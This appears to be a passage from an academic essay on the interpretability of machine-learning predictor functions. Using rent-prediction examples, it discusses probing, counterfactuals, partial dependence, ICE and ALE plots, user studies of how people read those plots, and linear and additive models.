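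An agent who knows only that the function is additive, meaning that it is a sum of parts that each depend on one input, can still draw some inferences. A given change in area then has the same effect at every distance, but the effect may depend on the starting area. For example, a predictor might add 12 euros for each square metre up to 80 and 6 for each one above that, and subtract 50 per kilometre. An agent who finds that going from 60 to 70 square metres adds 120 euros at 4 kilometres can infer that it adds 120 at any other distance. She cannot infer that going from 90 to 100 adds only 60. The four-cell predictor is not additive, since going from 60 to 81 square metres adds 300 euros at 4 kilometres and nothing at 2 kilometres.

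Both of the original rent predictors are monotone, meaning that extra area never lowers the rent and extra distance never raises it. An agent who knows this can use a single output of the four-cell predictor to set limits on other rents. If the flat of 60 square metres at 4 kilometres costs 700 euros, every flat that is at least as large and no further out costs at least 700, and every flat that is no larger and no closer costs at most 700. Flats that are both larger and further out could cost more or less. The probe that returned zero is now useful too, because if the rents at 60 and 70 square metres are equal, the rents between them must also be equal.

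With many inputs, however, monotonicity helps little. Hinrichs, Novak and Woźniakowski (2010), in *The Curse of Dimensionality for Monotone and Convex Functions of Many Variables*, consider monotone functions of n inputs, with every input and the output between 0 and 1. They prove that it takes at least 2ⁿ(1 − 2ε) probes to guarantee an estimate of the average output to within ε. For ε = 0.1, that is at least 820 probes with ten inputs and 838,861 with twenty.

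Their proof constructs two monotone functions that give the same output at every probe but have very different averages. Suppose there are ten inputs and a single probe, at a point t whose coordinates add up to less than 5, where the output is 0. The function could be 0 everywhere, or it could be 0 only at points that do not exceed t in any coordinate and 1 at all others. The points where the second function is 0 fill at most 1/1,024 of the input space, so its average is almost 1. Each further probe reduces the gap between the two averages by at most another 1/1,024.

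Hinrichs and colleagues point out that the average is much easier to estimate with randomly chosen probes. About 100 of them give a typical error of at most 0.1, however many inputs there are. But someone who knows only the average output can't say what the function does with any particular input.

A bound on the slope lets an agent infer outputs from a known one, but less precisely as the inputs get further apart. If an extra square metre never changes the rent by more than 20 euros, and a flat of 60 square metres costs 820 euros, then a flat of 65 square metres at the same distance from the centre must cost between 720 and 920 euros. For a flat of 100 square metres, the range is 20 to 1,620 euros. The four-cell predictor has no such bound, because the rent jumps by 300 euros at 80 square metres, however small the step across that boundary.

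An agent who knows a slope bound can also calculate how many probes she needs to find out whether an input matters. Suppose she suspects that somewhere in a range of 100 square metres there is a bump, where the rent departs from an otherwise constant level by at least 100 euros. Since the slope is at most 20 euros per square metre, a bump inside the range must be at least 10 square metres wide, 5 on the way up and 5 on the way down. Each random probe therefore has at least a one in ten chance of hitting it, and 22 random probes will find it more than 90 per cent of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general result of this kind and show that the number of probes grows exponentially with the number of inputs. In their example, a model has a slope of at most 1 and ten inputs, such as ten pixels where a watermark appears. It takes roughly 20,000 probes to detect whether a 5 per cent change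 in these inputs can move the output by more than 1 per cent, again with a success rate above 90 per cent.

Smoothness alone does not keep the number of probes manageable either. *Learning Functions of Few Arbitrary Linear Parameters in High Dimensions* (2010) cites a result by Novak and Woźniakowski about a class of infinitely differentiable functions with n inputs. Approximating every function in the class to any useful accuracy takes at least 2 to the power n/2 probes, with n/2 rounded down. That is 32 probes for ten inputs and more than a quadrillion for a hundred. The paper adds that functions in real problems often have more structure, which can make them much easier to approximate.

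If an agent knows only that a function is piecewise constant, she can infer nothing beyond the region she is in. From the input of 60 square metres and 4 kilometres, she learns that the region's rent is 700 euros, but not where the region ends or what the rent is in the next one. For that she needs to know the partition. Räz therefore says that we grasp such functions from the top down, first the regions and then their values.

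### How many probes it takes to fix a function

We can compare these assumptions by counting the probes each one requires, that is, how many outputs a person must see before they can work out the rest. Suppose a function has n inputs, and each can take k values, or levels.

A linear function of n inputs takes n + 1 probes, one for the output at a starting point and one for each input's weight. An additive function takes n(k − 1) + 1, because the person must try the starting point and then each of the other k − 1 levels of every input. If inputs may also interact in pairs, but not in larger groups, the person must additionally try, for every pair, each combination of levels other than the starting ones. With no assumption about the function, the person has to try all kⁿ combinations, because no output can be inferred from the others.

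| What the person knows about the function | Number of probes | 10 inputs, 5 levels each | Rents on the agency's form |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is linear | n + 1 | 11 | 3 |
| It is additive | n(k − 1) + 1 | 41 | 231 |
| Inputs interact at most in pairs | n(k − 1) + 1 + (k − 1)²n(n − 1)/2 | 761 | 13,231 |
| Nothing | kⁿ | 9,765,625 | 13,231 |

The last column uses the 131 areas and 101 distances that the letting agency's form accepts. With only two inputs, allowing pairs to interact is the same as assuming nothing about the function's form.

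At one probe per second, 9,765,625 probes would take 113 days. A computer could make them much faster, but the person would then be like the table-holder, with a list of outputs far longer than hers and no rule for reading it. But the 11 probes of a linear function yield a formula that a person can reason with. A person must therefore know or assume the function's form before probing can give them a grasp of the whole.

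A developer often knows the form because they chose the kind of model, but an outsider has to guess it and may not notice a wrong guess. Suppose an agent assumes the four-cell predictor is additive and probes it from the usual flat, which costs 700 euros. Changing the area to 81 square metres adds 300 euros, and changing the distance to 2 kilometres adds 500. She infers that a flat of 81 square metres at 2 kilometres costs 1,500 euros, but the predictor gives 1,200. Probing that combination as well would have exposed the error. Even if the result had matched her prediction, the function might still have been non-additive elsewhere.

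Engineers and statisticians face the same problem in experiments and computer simulations. *Getting the Most from Minimal-Run Designs*, a chapter in a textbook on experiments, describes designs that test seven factors in only eight runs, matching the n + 1 of the linear case. Their major weakness is that the effects of single factors can't be separated from interactions between two factors. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* reports that the most popular way to test a model's sensitivity is to vary one input at a time, and gives a geometric proof that this is inefficient. If the inputs range over a cube, and every probe starts from the centre and changes one input, the probes all stay inside the largest ball that fits in the cube. With two inputs, this ball is a disc that fills 79 per cent of the square, but with ten inputs it fills only about 0.25 per cent of the cube.

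In an example from UABDivulga (2016), a chemical reaction may become explosive only for particular combinations of inputs, and someone who probes this way, always returning to the central values before changing the next input, will never find them.

### Counterfactual probes

The probes so far change the input and record what happens to the output. A counterfactual probe instead starts with a desired change in the output and searches for the smallest change to the input that produces it. Scholbeck and colleagues call such explanations the counterpart of finite differences.

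Suppose the owner of the flat at 4 kilometres wants to know the smallest change that would bring the predicted rent to at least 1,000 euros. The linear predictor gives 820, so the flat would need 15 more square metres, 3.6 kilometres less distance, or some mixture of the two. The four-cell predictor gives 700, and the flat would need 21 more square metres or 1 kilometre less distance.

Which of these changes is smallest depends on how the search weighs square metres against kilometres. If one kilometre counts as much as 10 square metres, the nearest alternative in the four-cell predictor is the same flat at 3 kilometres, with a rent of 1,200 euros. If one kilometre counts as much as 30 square metres, the nearest alternative is a flat of 81 square metres at 4 kilometres, with a rent of 1,000 euros. The owner therefore gets different advice from the same predictor function. Buijsman notes that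 a realistic measure of distance between inputs is very difficult to find in practice.

A complete search for the smallest change that alters the output gives more information than an ordinary probe. If that change is one kilometre, every flat closer to the original, by the chosen measure, has the same predicted rent. But to be sure of this, someone who can only submit inputs must either try every closer flat or know enough about the function's form to rule out a different prediction.

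In *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning* (2022), Watson describes a model that diagnoses a man called Jack with a rare disease, although he has no symptoms. To find out why, someone could alter Jack's data until the diagnosis changes. Watson says that if the model no longer predicts the disease when Jack's heart rate is lower and everything else is the same, we may conclude that heart rate is responsible for the original prediction. But a change in another measurement might also have reversed the diagnosis, and the same drop in heart rate might make no difference for a patient whose other measurements differ from Jack's.

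### Inputs that never occur

A probe that changes some inputs and holds the rest fixed can easily produce a combination that never occurs. A person with Jack's other measurements and a much lower heart rate, for example, may be biologically impossible. Scholbeck and colleagues take a record of a Boston district and raise the average number of rooms per dwelling from 6.54 to 7.54, leaving the other twelve inputs unchanged. The altered record may not resemble any real district. Watson reports a more extreme case from Hooker and Mentch, who criticise methods that shuffle the values of one input across the records. If a model takes both sex and pregnancy status as inputs, shuffling pregnancy status makes it predict outcomes for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women.

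A model's outputs can be erratic for inputs outside the range of its training data, because no data constrained them there. Scholbeck and colleagues show this with a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees. They trained it on a single input between −5 and 5, where the true output was roughly the square of the input. When they increased the input by 1 from starting points above 4, the new input fell outside the training range and the changes in output became irregular. They recommend reducing the step until the new input stays within the range of the data, and leaving out starting points that lie outside it. They admit that how to decide which points are outside is debatable.

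For functional interpretability, the irregular differences are correct, because the predictor function does give these outputs for these inputs. But a person may wrongly generalise from them to inputs that do occur. Two predictors could agree on every realistic flat and differ only on flats of 20 square metres with six bedrooms, and probes of such flats would make them look very different. A person who needs to anticipate the model in use would learn more by probing realistic flats.

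If many combinations never occur, the number of realistic ones can be far below kⁿ. Someone who does not know the function's form then has fewer combinations to try, provided they know which ones are realistic. An auditor looking for faults may also want to try the unrealistic ones, since a typing error or a deliberate attack could produce them.

### Causal intervention or mathematical comparison

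Philosophers disagree about what a person does when probing a model. Watson holds that all interpretable machine learning is causal. On this view, which follows James Woodward's theory of explanation, an explanation identifies variables that would bring about the outcome if set to certain values and alter it if set to others. Probing a model is then an intervention on it, and an unusually easy one. Scientists who study patients can't observe what would have happened to the same person without the treatment, and can never rule out every hidden common cause. But if a model is fixed, deterministic and open to queries, an investigator can change each input and observe the output directly.

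Buijsman argues that this treats a mathematical object as a physical one. Running a model on a computer is a causal process, but the model itself is an abstract object that many computers can run. Its outputs depend on its inputs as a sum depends on the numbers added, and nothing causes 2 + 2 to be 4. On this reading, a probe compares the values of a function at two points, and running the program is just a convenient way to find them.

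Much of the causal theory still applies. Buijsman removes the word "cause" from Woodward's four conditions for an intervention and finds that changes to a model's input can meet the revised conditions. For instance, one condition requires an intervention on X to affect Y only through X. A change to a model's input meets this condition because it can affect the output only through the function.

The harder problem for the mathematical reading is direction. Given the formula and a distance of 4 kilometres, one can calculate the rent from the area or the area from the rent. Yet people explain the rent by the area and not the reverse. Some philosophers answer that the dependence runs one way because a given change in the output could come from many changes in the input. Buijsman replies that counterfactual methods return a single nearest input once someone has chosen a measure of distance between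 inputs, so the reverse dependence can be just as definite. Buijsman's own answer is that any computer running the program must have the input before it can calculate the output.

Little of this matters in practice for grasping a predictor function. Both sides would make the same probes and, as long as the computer works properly, accept the same answers. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski's criterion also fits either reading, because they allow that some dependencies are causal and others may be formal. The problem of direction matters more for explanation than for grasping, since an agent who can work out which flats would rent for 820 euros shows as good a grasp of the formula as one who can work out a given flat's rent.

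When the computer makes an error, whether a probe succeeds depends on the reading. Suppose a bug makes the agency's program display 840 euros for the flat of 60 square metres at 4 kilometres. The probe succeeds as an intervention on the machine, because it shows what the machine does with the input, but it fails as a comparison of values of f(a, d) = 300 + 12a − 50d, because the correct value is 820. The mathematical reading suits functional interpretability better, since functional interpretability concerns the function, though someone who has to rely on the agency's program may care more about the machine.

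The word "intervention" can also suggest a change in the world, so Watson separates two levels, the model and the system it describes. Lowering the number in Jack's heart-rate field changes the model's diagnosis. A drug that lowered his actual heart rate might also change his other measurements, and might not affect whether he has the disease. His doctor would need medical evidence to find out, however thoroughly she had probed the model.

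## Reading a function's behaviour from plots

A plot shows the results of many probes, each of which compares two outputs, so a person can see how the output changes across a range of values for an input.

When distance is held at 4 kilometres, the four-cell rent predictor's graph of rent against floor area is level at 700 euros until 80 square metres, then jumps to 1,000 euros and stays there. Anyone who can read graphs can see at once that more space never lowers the rent at this distance and that the rent changes only at one threshold. Someone with only the letting agency's table would have to check 131 entries to be sure of the same things.

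Other curves have turning points, where the output stops rising and begins to fall. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) includes curves for a model that predicts bicycle rentals from the hour of the day and other inputs. On working days the curve peaks during the morning and evening commutes, while on days off it has one broad peak around midday. The steeper the curve, the faster the prediction changes.

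All of these are qualitative consequences in De Regt and Dieks's sense, since the reader recognises them without exact calculation. Someone who can read them off a plot therefore meets De Regt and Dieks's criterion for the part of the function that the plot covers. The plot is less precise than the table, though. A reader might estimate the linear predictor's rent for the usual flat as "a little over 800", where the table gives 820. By Kuorikoski and Ylikoski's standard, the table is therefore better for questions about single flats and the plot for questions about trends.

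Reading a plot is also a skill. *Visual Representations in Science* (Mößner, 2018) uses Alan Chalmers's comparison of a botanist and a layperson travelling through the Australian bush. The botanist notices more about the plants because she already knows about them. Likewise, someone who has never seen a threshold in a graph may mistake the jump at 80 square metres for a printing error.

### Whether understanding requires pictures

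De Regt (2014), in *Visualization as a tool for understanding*, argues that visualisation is an effective tool for scientific understanding but not necessary for it. The main evidence comes from the early history of quantum physics, which De Haro and de Regt (2018), in *A precipice below which lies absurdity?*, also recount.

In 1925 Werner Heisenberg developed matrix mechanics, a theory that related observable quantities, such as the frequencies of spectral lines, without giving a picture of the atom in space and time. Physicists around Copenhagen welcomed it, but most others ignored it, partly because they could not visualise what it described. Using it to explain even the spectrum of hydrogen was extremely complicated. MacTutor's *Wave versus matrix mechanics* quotes Erwin Schrödinger, who wrote in 1926 that he felt "discouraged not to say repelled" by the theory's algebra and its "lack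 of visualizability". His own wave mechanics, which represented the atom by waves, suited most physicists' skills much better and gave the hydrogen spectrum quite easily.

Schrödinger concluded that people cannot understand what they cannot picture in space and time. De Haro and de Regt accept that the pictures made his theory easier to use, but reject the conclusion. The pictures soon failed for systems of more than one particle, because the wave function of n particles is a wave in 3n dimensions. Physicists found other tools, including the diagrams that Richard Feynman proposed in 1948, which simplify calculations without depicting physical processes. Physicists needed training and practice to use them well. De Haro and de Regt call visualisation a "contingently dominant" tool, meaning that many scientists prefer it but could do without it.

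Mößner (2014), in *Visual Information and Scientific Understanding*, argues by contrast that at least some scientific visualisations are indispensable, particularly for learning. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, since a person could need a picture to learn something and no longer need it afterwards. Among predictor functions, the linear formula is a simple example that supports de Regt, because the colleague who reasons from it needs no picture.

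Visualisations help scientists to reason, but they can also limit that reasoning. In *Do you see it this way?*, Boumans and Morgan (2023) study how economists made sense of business cycles by drawing them. According to a summary published by Morgan's university (LSE, 2023), nobody observes a business cycle directly. Economists have tables and charts of many separate series, none of which gives a well-rounded view, so they take these apart and combine similar parts into a new whole, the cycle. Several of the standard plots of predictor functions are constructions of this kind, and the plotted line may not match the model's behaviour for any single case.

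### Plotting a function of many inputs

A graph can show a whole function only if the function has one or two inputs. With one input the graph is a line, and with two it is a surface, which people usually draw as contour lines or as a heatmap, where colours stand for outputs. The agency could draw either rent predictor in full, but a model with twelve inputs would need a graph in thirteen dimensions. Analysts therefore draw curves of the output against one input at a time, and they have to decide how to handle the other inputs.

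The most common choice is to average over them. Jerome Friedman introduced the partial dependence plot in 2001. To compute it for input j, one sets that input to the value x in every recorded case, leaves the other inputs as they are, and averages the predictions:

PDⱼ(x) = (1/n) · Σᵢ f(x, cᵢ).

Here n is the number of cases and cᵢ stands for the other inputs of case i. Computing this average for a range of values of x gives the curve. For the rent predictors, the height of the curve at 70 square metres is the average rent the model would predict if every flat in the records had an area of 70 square metres but kept its location.

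Instead of averaging, one can draw a separate line for each case:

ICEᵢ(x) = f(x, cᵢ).

*Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) proposed these lines and called them individual conditional expectation curves. The partial dependence curve is their average. *The What-If Tool* (2019) describes software for probing models that shows both the curve for one chosen case and the average over all cases, so a user can check whether the two agree.

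A third plot shows accumulated local effects, or ALE, and comes from Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*. It averages small changes in the prediction instead of the predictions themselves. The analyst cuts the range of the input into intervals with boundaries z₀ < z₁ < … < z_K. For each interval k, the analyst takes only the nₖ cases that lie in it, moves each from the lower boundary to the upper one, and averages the changes:

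Δₖ = (1/nₖ) · Σᵢ [f(zₖ, cᵢ) − f(zₖ₋₁, cᵢ)].

The height of the ALE curve at zₘ is Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₘ, minus a constant that makes the curve average zero over the data. ALE also requires fewer model outputs. With 200 flats and 50 positions along the axis, a partial dependence plot needs 10,000 and an ALE plot needs 400.

For an additive function, the choice among these plots hardly matters. If f(a, d) = g(a) + h(d), every individual curve for area has the shape of g and differs from the others only in height. The average of the curves has the same shape, and so does the ALE curve if its intervals are fine enough. When inputs interact, the plots differ in shape.

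### A flat plot of a function that is not flat

Suppose a third rent predictor has the formula

f(a, d) = 900 + 5(a − 60)(d − 4),

and that in the records area and distance are independent and average 60 square metres and 4 kilometres. To get the partial dependence on area, we average over the distances. The average of d − 4 is zero, so the second term disappears, and PD(a) = 900 for every area. The plot is a level line. By the same calculation the plot for distance is level too, and someone who had only these two plots would probably conclude that the model predicts 900 euros for every flat.

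In fact the prediction for 100 square metres is 1,700 euros at 8 kilometres and 300 euros at 1 kilometre. At a fixed distance, each extra square metre changes the rent by 5(d − 4) euros, which is −10 at 2 kilometres and +10 at 6 kilometres. Drawing one line for each of five distances makes this plain:

| Distance | Change per m² | Rent at 40 m² | Rent at 60 m² | Rent at 80 m² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
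| 2 km | −10 | 1,100 | 900 | 700 |
| 3 km | −5 | 1,000 | 900 | 800 |
| 4 km | 0 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| 5 km | +5 | 800 | 900 | 1,000 |
| 6 km | +10 | 700 | 900 | 1,100 |
| Average (partial dependence) | 0 | 900 | 900 | 900 |

The individual lines cross at 60 square metres and fan out on both sides. They show that area has a large effect on the prediction, and that another input determines whether a larger area raises or lowers it. Colouring each line by distance shows that this input is distance.

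The same thing happens with trained models. Goldstein and colleagues generated 1,000 cases in which the output fell steeply with one input when a second input was negative, and rose just as steeply when the second was positive. They trained a boosted model, which adds up many small decision trees, on these cases. In its partial dependence plot, the first input appeared to have no meaningful effect, but the individual curves formed two groups, one sloping up and one sloping down.

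In a random forest trained on house prices in Boston, the average curve for the age of the homes was nearly flat. When Goldstein and colleagues shifted the individual curves to start from the same point, some rose and others fell, with gaps of up to about 14 per cent of the range of prices. Colouring the curves by number of rooms suggested that the predicted price rose with age in districts with larger homes and fell with age in districts with smaller ones. They also plotted the slopes of the curves, which were close to zero for all districts up to an age of about 60 and spread out only after that.

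With a thousand cases, the lines can cover one another, so analysts sometimes split the cases into groups whose curves have similar shapes and draw one average for each group. In the rent example, splitting at 4 kilometres would give one line that falls by 7.5 euros per square metre for the two nearer distances and another that rises by 7.5 for the two further ones. The two lines show more than a level line does, but they still hide the difference between 5 and 6 kilometres.

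A philosophical paper also called *Peeking Inside the Black Box* argues that a picture of a computer model can be evidence about the model because the picture depends on it, so that if the model lacked certain features, they would not appear in the picture. This is only partly true of partial dependence plots. If the average curve rises, at least one individual curve must rise as well, so the rise does come from the model. But the average curve can be flat either because the input has no effect or because strong effects cancel.

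*How Much Can We See?* (2019) measures how well a partial dependence curve accounts for a model by comparing the model's predictions with the curve's values. For our predictor, the curve accounts for none of the variation in rents. A scatterplot of predictions against curve values would show this immediately, because every flat has the same curve value, 900, while the predictions range widely.

### Averaging over flats that do not exist

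So far area and distance have been independent. Suppose instead that larger flats tend to be further out, and that flats of a square metres are on average 4 + (a − 60)/20 kilometres from the centre. Flats of 20 square metres are then on average 2 kilometres out, and flats of 100 square metres 6 kilometres. To compute the partial dependence at 20 square metres, one still combines that area with every distance in the records, including distances where no flats are that small.

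Apley shows how much this can distort the curve, using an example of 200 cases with two almost equal inputs. The true output is the first input plus the square of the second. Apley fitted a decision tree with 100 leaves. The partial dependence curve was much too high at low values of the first input, because it included the tree's predictions for those values combined with high values of the second input. There were no data for those combinations, and the tree's predictions there were far too large. Apley then trained a small neural network on each of 50 new datasets of the same kind, with some noise in the output. The ALE curves were close to the true effects every time, while many of the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful.

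Apley judges the curves by the process that generated the data. The partial dependence curve is a correct average of the predictor function, but it doesn't show how much of that average comes from inputs that never occur.

Averaging, at each area, only over the flats that have roughly that area avoids this error but mixes the effect of area with that of distance. For the linear predictor, an extra square metre adds 12 euros, but in these records it also goes with 0.05 kilometres of extra distance, which takes off 2.50 euros. The resulting curve would rise by only 9.50 euros per square metre. ALE separates the two effects by changing each flat's area while keeping its distance fixed. When the analyst changes a flat's area from 60 to 65 square metres, the distance term cancels in the difference between the two predictions, and the slope comes out at 12 euros per square metre.

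ALE curves can mislead when correlated inputs also interact. For f = 900 + 5(a − 60)(d − 4) with the correlated records, the partial dependence plot for area is still level, but the ALE curve is a parabola, (a − 60)²/8 plus a constant, with its lowest point at 60 square metres. The curve correctly shows that a little more space lowers the rent of a typical small flat, which is near the centre, and raises the rent of a typical large flat, which is far out. At any fixed distance, though, the rent changes along a straight line as area grows, so no flat's rent first falls and then rises, as a reader would naturally take the curve to mean. Apley discusses the general form of this example and considers it unclear whether either curve is the better summary. Apley advises looking at both inputs together where the interaction is strong.

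The disagreement extends to rankings of inputs. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) reports that when inputs are highly correlated, importance scores often differ drastically depending on whether the method averages over all combinations of input values or only over likely ones.

*Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) advises against partial dependence plots when inputs are highly correlated or interact strongly, or when the dataset is small, and recommends adding individual curves. These curves expose interactions, but correlated inputs remain a problem because each curve follows one case through values it might never have. Goldstein and colleagues put a dot on each curve at the case's actual value, so readers can at least see how far the rest of the curve is from any record.

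### Axes, bins and smoothing

How steep a curve looks depends on its vertical axis. Over the range the agency's form accepts, area changes the linear predictor's rent by 1,560 euros and distance changes it by 500. If the plotting software stretches each line to fill its own panel, the two inputs will appear equally important. A 5-euro ripple will look large on an axis that runs from 895 to 905.

*VINE* (2019) distinguishes plots that show the predicted value on the vertical axis from centred plots, which show the difference from the average prediction. A centred plot for area might show +240 at 80 square metres, and a careless reader could mistake this difference for the predicted rent.

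The vertical axis may also use unfamiliar units. In the medical plots of *BRP-GABLE* (2026), it shows the logarithm of a relative hazard, so a rise of 0.7 anywhere on the curve roughly doubles the hazard. For models that predict probabilities, the axis often shows the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that an event happens and the probability that it doesn't. Going from 0 to 1 on this scale raises the probability from 50 to 73 per cent, but going from 3 to 4 raises it only from 95 to 98 per cent. A sloping straight line on a log-odds axis is therefore a curve in probability, and a reader who forgets this will misjudge where the predicted probability is most sensitive to the input.

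The choice of points to plot distorts thresholds most. Suppose the software evaluates the four-cell predictor at 4 kilometres for areas of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 square metres and joins the results. The line is level at 700 euros up to 80 square metres and then climbs steadily to 1,000 euros at 100. A reader would estimate the rent of an 81-square-metre flat at 715 euros, but the predictor gives 1,000. Smoothing the line would turn the climb into a gentle S-shape and hide the threshold further.

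ALE curves have this problem too, because they show only the total change across each interval. *BRP-GABLE* uses 20 intervals with roughly equal numbers of cases, which is a reasonable way to keep the averages stable but makes the intervals widest where cases are rarest. If few flats have more than 110 square metres, one interval could cover everything from 110 to 150, and a threshold at 120 would look like a slow rise.

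A curve can also look smooth or jagged because of the function itself. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) notes that differently configured additive models can predict about equally well while their plots look quite different. The plots differ because the models are different predictor functions, not because of how the curves were drawn.

*On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning* (2018) recommends comparing a curve with a histogram of the input to show where the curve is based on few cases. *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025) describes an interface that does this by placing a bar chart of the number of cases directly below the partial dependence curve. Clinicians can then judge whether a bend in the curve reflects many patients or only a few.

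### How accurately people read these plots

*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* reports an online experiment with 25 people, from novices to experts in machine learning. They answered multiple-choice questions about how the predicted number of bicycle rentals changes with the hour of the day. In one condition, they saw a plot with separate curves for different circumstances, such as working days and days off. In the other, they had to combine a single main curve with heatmaps showing how the hour interacts with other inputs.

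| Question or group | Separate curves | Main curve and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 54% correct | 34% correct |
| How long until the prediction falls by 50 rentals | 40% | 12% |
| The other question | 68% | 56% |
| Advanced users and experts only | 65% | 31% |

Three of the 25 people answered the question about 50 rentals correctly from the heatmaps. With eight or fewer answer options, random guessing would have done at least as well on average, so the heatmaps may have misled people and not just left them unsure. People with more expertise were no more accurate with heatmaps, although heatmaps are a standard tool in the field.

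The percentages make the comparison look stronger than it is. Each condition had only two questions about the rental model, and everyone saw the separate curves first, after a warm-up with plots of the same kind. The two displays also showed different models, so participants were not reading the same function in two forms. Even so, participants clearly had trouble with the separate curves. They had written instructions and got 83 per cent of the warm-up questions right on a small artificial model, but they got nearly half the questions wrong on the realistic one.

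*FINCH* (2025) reports a study of experienced machine-learning users, all but one of whom knew partial dependence plots well. They tried a tool that starts with the curve for one input and narrows down the cases each time the user adds another. They quickly understood the display for a single input, and with some help they could use it with several. But all of them struggled with the part that showed interactions, and only three eventually felt that they understood it.

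Both studies suggest that people read single curves fairly well but have trouble combining several displays. This is a serious limitation because a model with twelve inputs has twelve partial dependence plots and 66 possible heatmaps. In 2019, *How Much Can We See?* could cite no research on how far people can combine more than two partial dependence plots into a picture of a model's behaviour.

The questions in the bicycle experiment were about changes within the plotted range. Extending a curve past its end is riskier. If a plot of the earlier additive predictor, whose rate drops from 12 to 6 euros per square metre at 80 square metres, stops at that point, it shows only a straight line. Someone who extends the line to 120 square metres will overestimate the rent by 240 euros, however accurately they read the plot.

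### Whether plots produce confidence instead of grasp

A critic could go further and argue that plots mainly make people feel that they understand. A curve is easy to look at and seldom looks incomplete. Participants in the *FINCH* study gave largely positive answers to the questionnaire even though most of them could not make sense of the interaction display. In the bicycle experiment, people found the separate curves easier to use and felt more confident with them, but answered 46 per cent of the questions wrongly. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) tested people separately on what an explanation of a model stated and on what it left unspecified, and warns that they read too much into the unspecified part. Readers can easily make that mistake with the flat plot at 900 euros, which leaves the effect at any particular distance unspecified, by assuming that there is no effect.

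The reply is that confidence was never the criterion for grasp, as the case of the confident letting agent showed. De Haro and de Regt describe the ability to recognise qualitative consequences as an objective test of a person's skills. The bicycle experiment applied such a test, and it could separate the two displays because it measured correct answers as well as confidence. On this view, the people who answered wrongly did not grasp that part of the function, and those who answered correctly had some evidence that they did. The results show that plots often fail, but plots may still give a real grasp when they succeed.

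The reply works only if the questions are about the function. Suppose an examiner shows someone the level partial dependence plot and asks what it shows about area. The person correctly answers "on average, no change" and passes. If the examiner instead asks what 20 more square metres would do to the rent of a flat 6 kilometres out, the same person will probably say "nothing", although the model predicts a change of 200 euros. Skill at reading the plot cannot prevent this error, because the plot does not contain the information. The person would have to know that a level average can hide opposite slopes, and ask for the individual curves.

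## Grasping through the form of the function: linear and additive models

The level plot leaves out how the effects of area and distance depend on each other, but this is visible in the formula behind it, f(a, d) = 900 + 5(a − 60)(d − 4). Anyone who knows the notation can see that the formula multiplies area by distance, so the effect of each must depend on the other, without calculating any rents. Räz calls this grasping through the form of the predictor function. He adds it to manipulation and visualisation, the two routes to grasping that he takes from the philosophy of understanding, and notes that philosophers have paid it little attention.

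Unlike a probe or a plot, a formula gives the output for every input, so a person can use it to reason about cases that nobody has tried. With the linear rent predictor, f(a, d) = 300 + 12a − 50d, adding 25 square metres and 3 kilometres to any flat changes its rent by 300 − 150 = 150 euros. Because area has a plus sign and distance a minus sign, the highest rent on the agency's form is for the largest flat at the shortest distance. That rent is 2,100 euros, and the lowest is 40 euros, for 20 square metres at 10 kilometres. The formula also shows where the predictions stop making sense. The rent of a 20-square-metre flat reaches zero at 10.8 kilometres, so the calculator user who was surprised by minus 60 euros at 12 kilometres could have predicted a negative rent from the formula.

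How easily people can do this depends on what the formula contains. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, collected 334 responses to an online survey about randomly generated formulas. Respondents estimated outputs, matched formulas to graphs, and judged whether a function was bounded or ever negative. For each type of formula, the researchers multiplied the share of correct answers by the respondents' confidence and fitted a linear model to the result:

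score = 79.1 − 0.2 × symbols − 0.5 × operations − 3.4 × non-arithmetic operations − 4.5 × nestings of one non-arithmetic operation in another.

The rent formula has nine symbols, four of them operations, and scores about 75, while the much shorter sin(√a) scores about 66. Length therefore seems to matter less than hard-to-picture operations such as sines and roots, especially when nested. But the model accounts for only about half the variation in the scores, and the scores rise with confidence as well as correct answers. The formulas also had at most four variables, so the survey doesn't cover cases with forty.

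### Four properties of linear models

Räz lists four properties that make linear models interpretable, and they support different routes to grasping.

With two inputs, the graph of a linear function is a tilted plane. With more inputs it is a hyperplane, the equivalent of a plane in higher dimensions. This simple geometry helps people visualise the function, but Räz finds it implausible that a linear model stops being interpretable when a third input makes the graph impossible to draw. Someone who knows that the surface is flat can still conclude that it has no bumps or turning points.

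The weight 12 is a parameter of the model and also describes how the function behaves, since each extra square metre adds 12 euros to the prediction. This helps a reader grasp the function through its form. The parameters of a neural network can't be translated into behaviour so directly.

**Additivity.** A person can consider each input's contribution separately and then add them up. This also supports grasping through form.

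A linear function behaves the same way everywhere, so what a person learns by changing the inputs around one point holds for the whole function. The function's form also helps, because the person can see from it that the function is linear.

Räz acknowledges that these properties overlap and that the list may be incomplete. A reader of the rent formula will probably use several of the properties at once without noticing.

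### Additive models: separate the inputs, then look at each one

Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani developed generalised additive models in the 1980s. These models keep the sum but replace each weight with a function:

f(x) = α + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

Each component function depends on one input and may have almost any shape. A developer can keep some components linear and let others curve.

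Suppose an additive rent predictor has the form

f(a, d) = 860 + 12(a − 60) + h(d),

where h is a curve that the training produced:

| Distance | 0 km | 2 km | 4 km | 6 km | 8 km | 10 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h(d) | −40 | 0 | −40 | −160 | −360 | −640 |

Räz describes grasping such a function as a two-stage process. The person first sees from the form that area and distance affect the rent separately, but the form does not show how distance affects it. The person then looks at a plot of h, which rises until about 2 kilometres and then falls more and more steeply. The person needs both stages to conclude, for example, that moving from 6 to 8 kilometres lowers the rent of every flat by 200 euros, and that about 17 extra square metres would offset this.

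*dnamite* (2025), a paper on software for additive models, points out that the curve of a component shows the input's exact contribution to the sum. This makes the plot safer to read than the partial dependence plots discussed earlier, which can hide opposite effects by averaging them.

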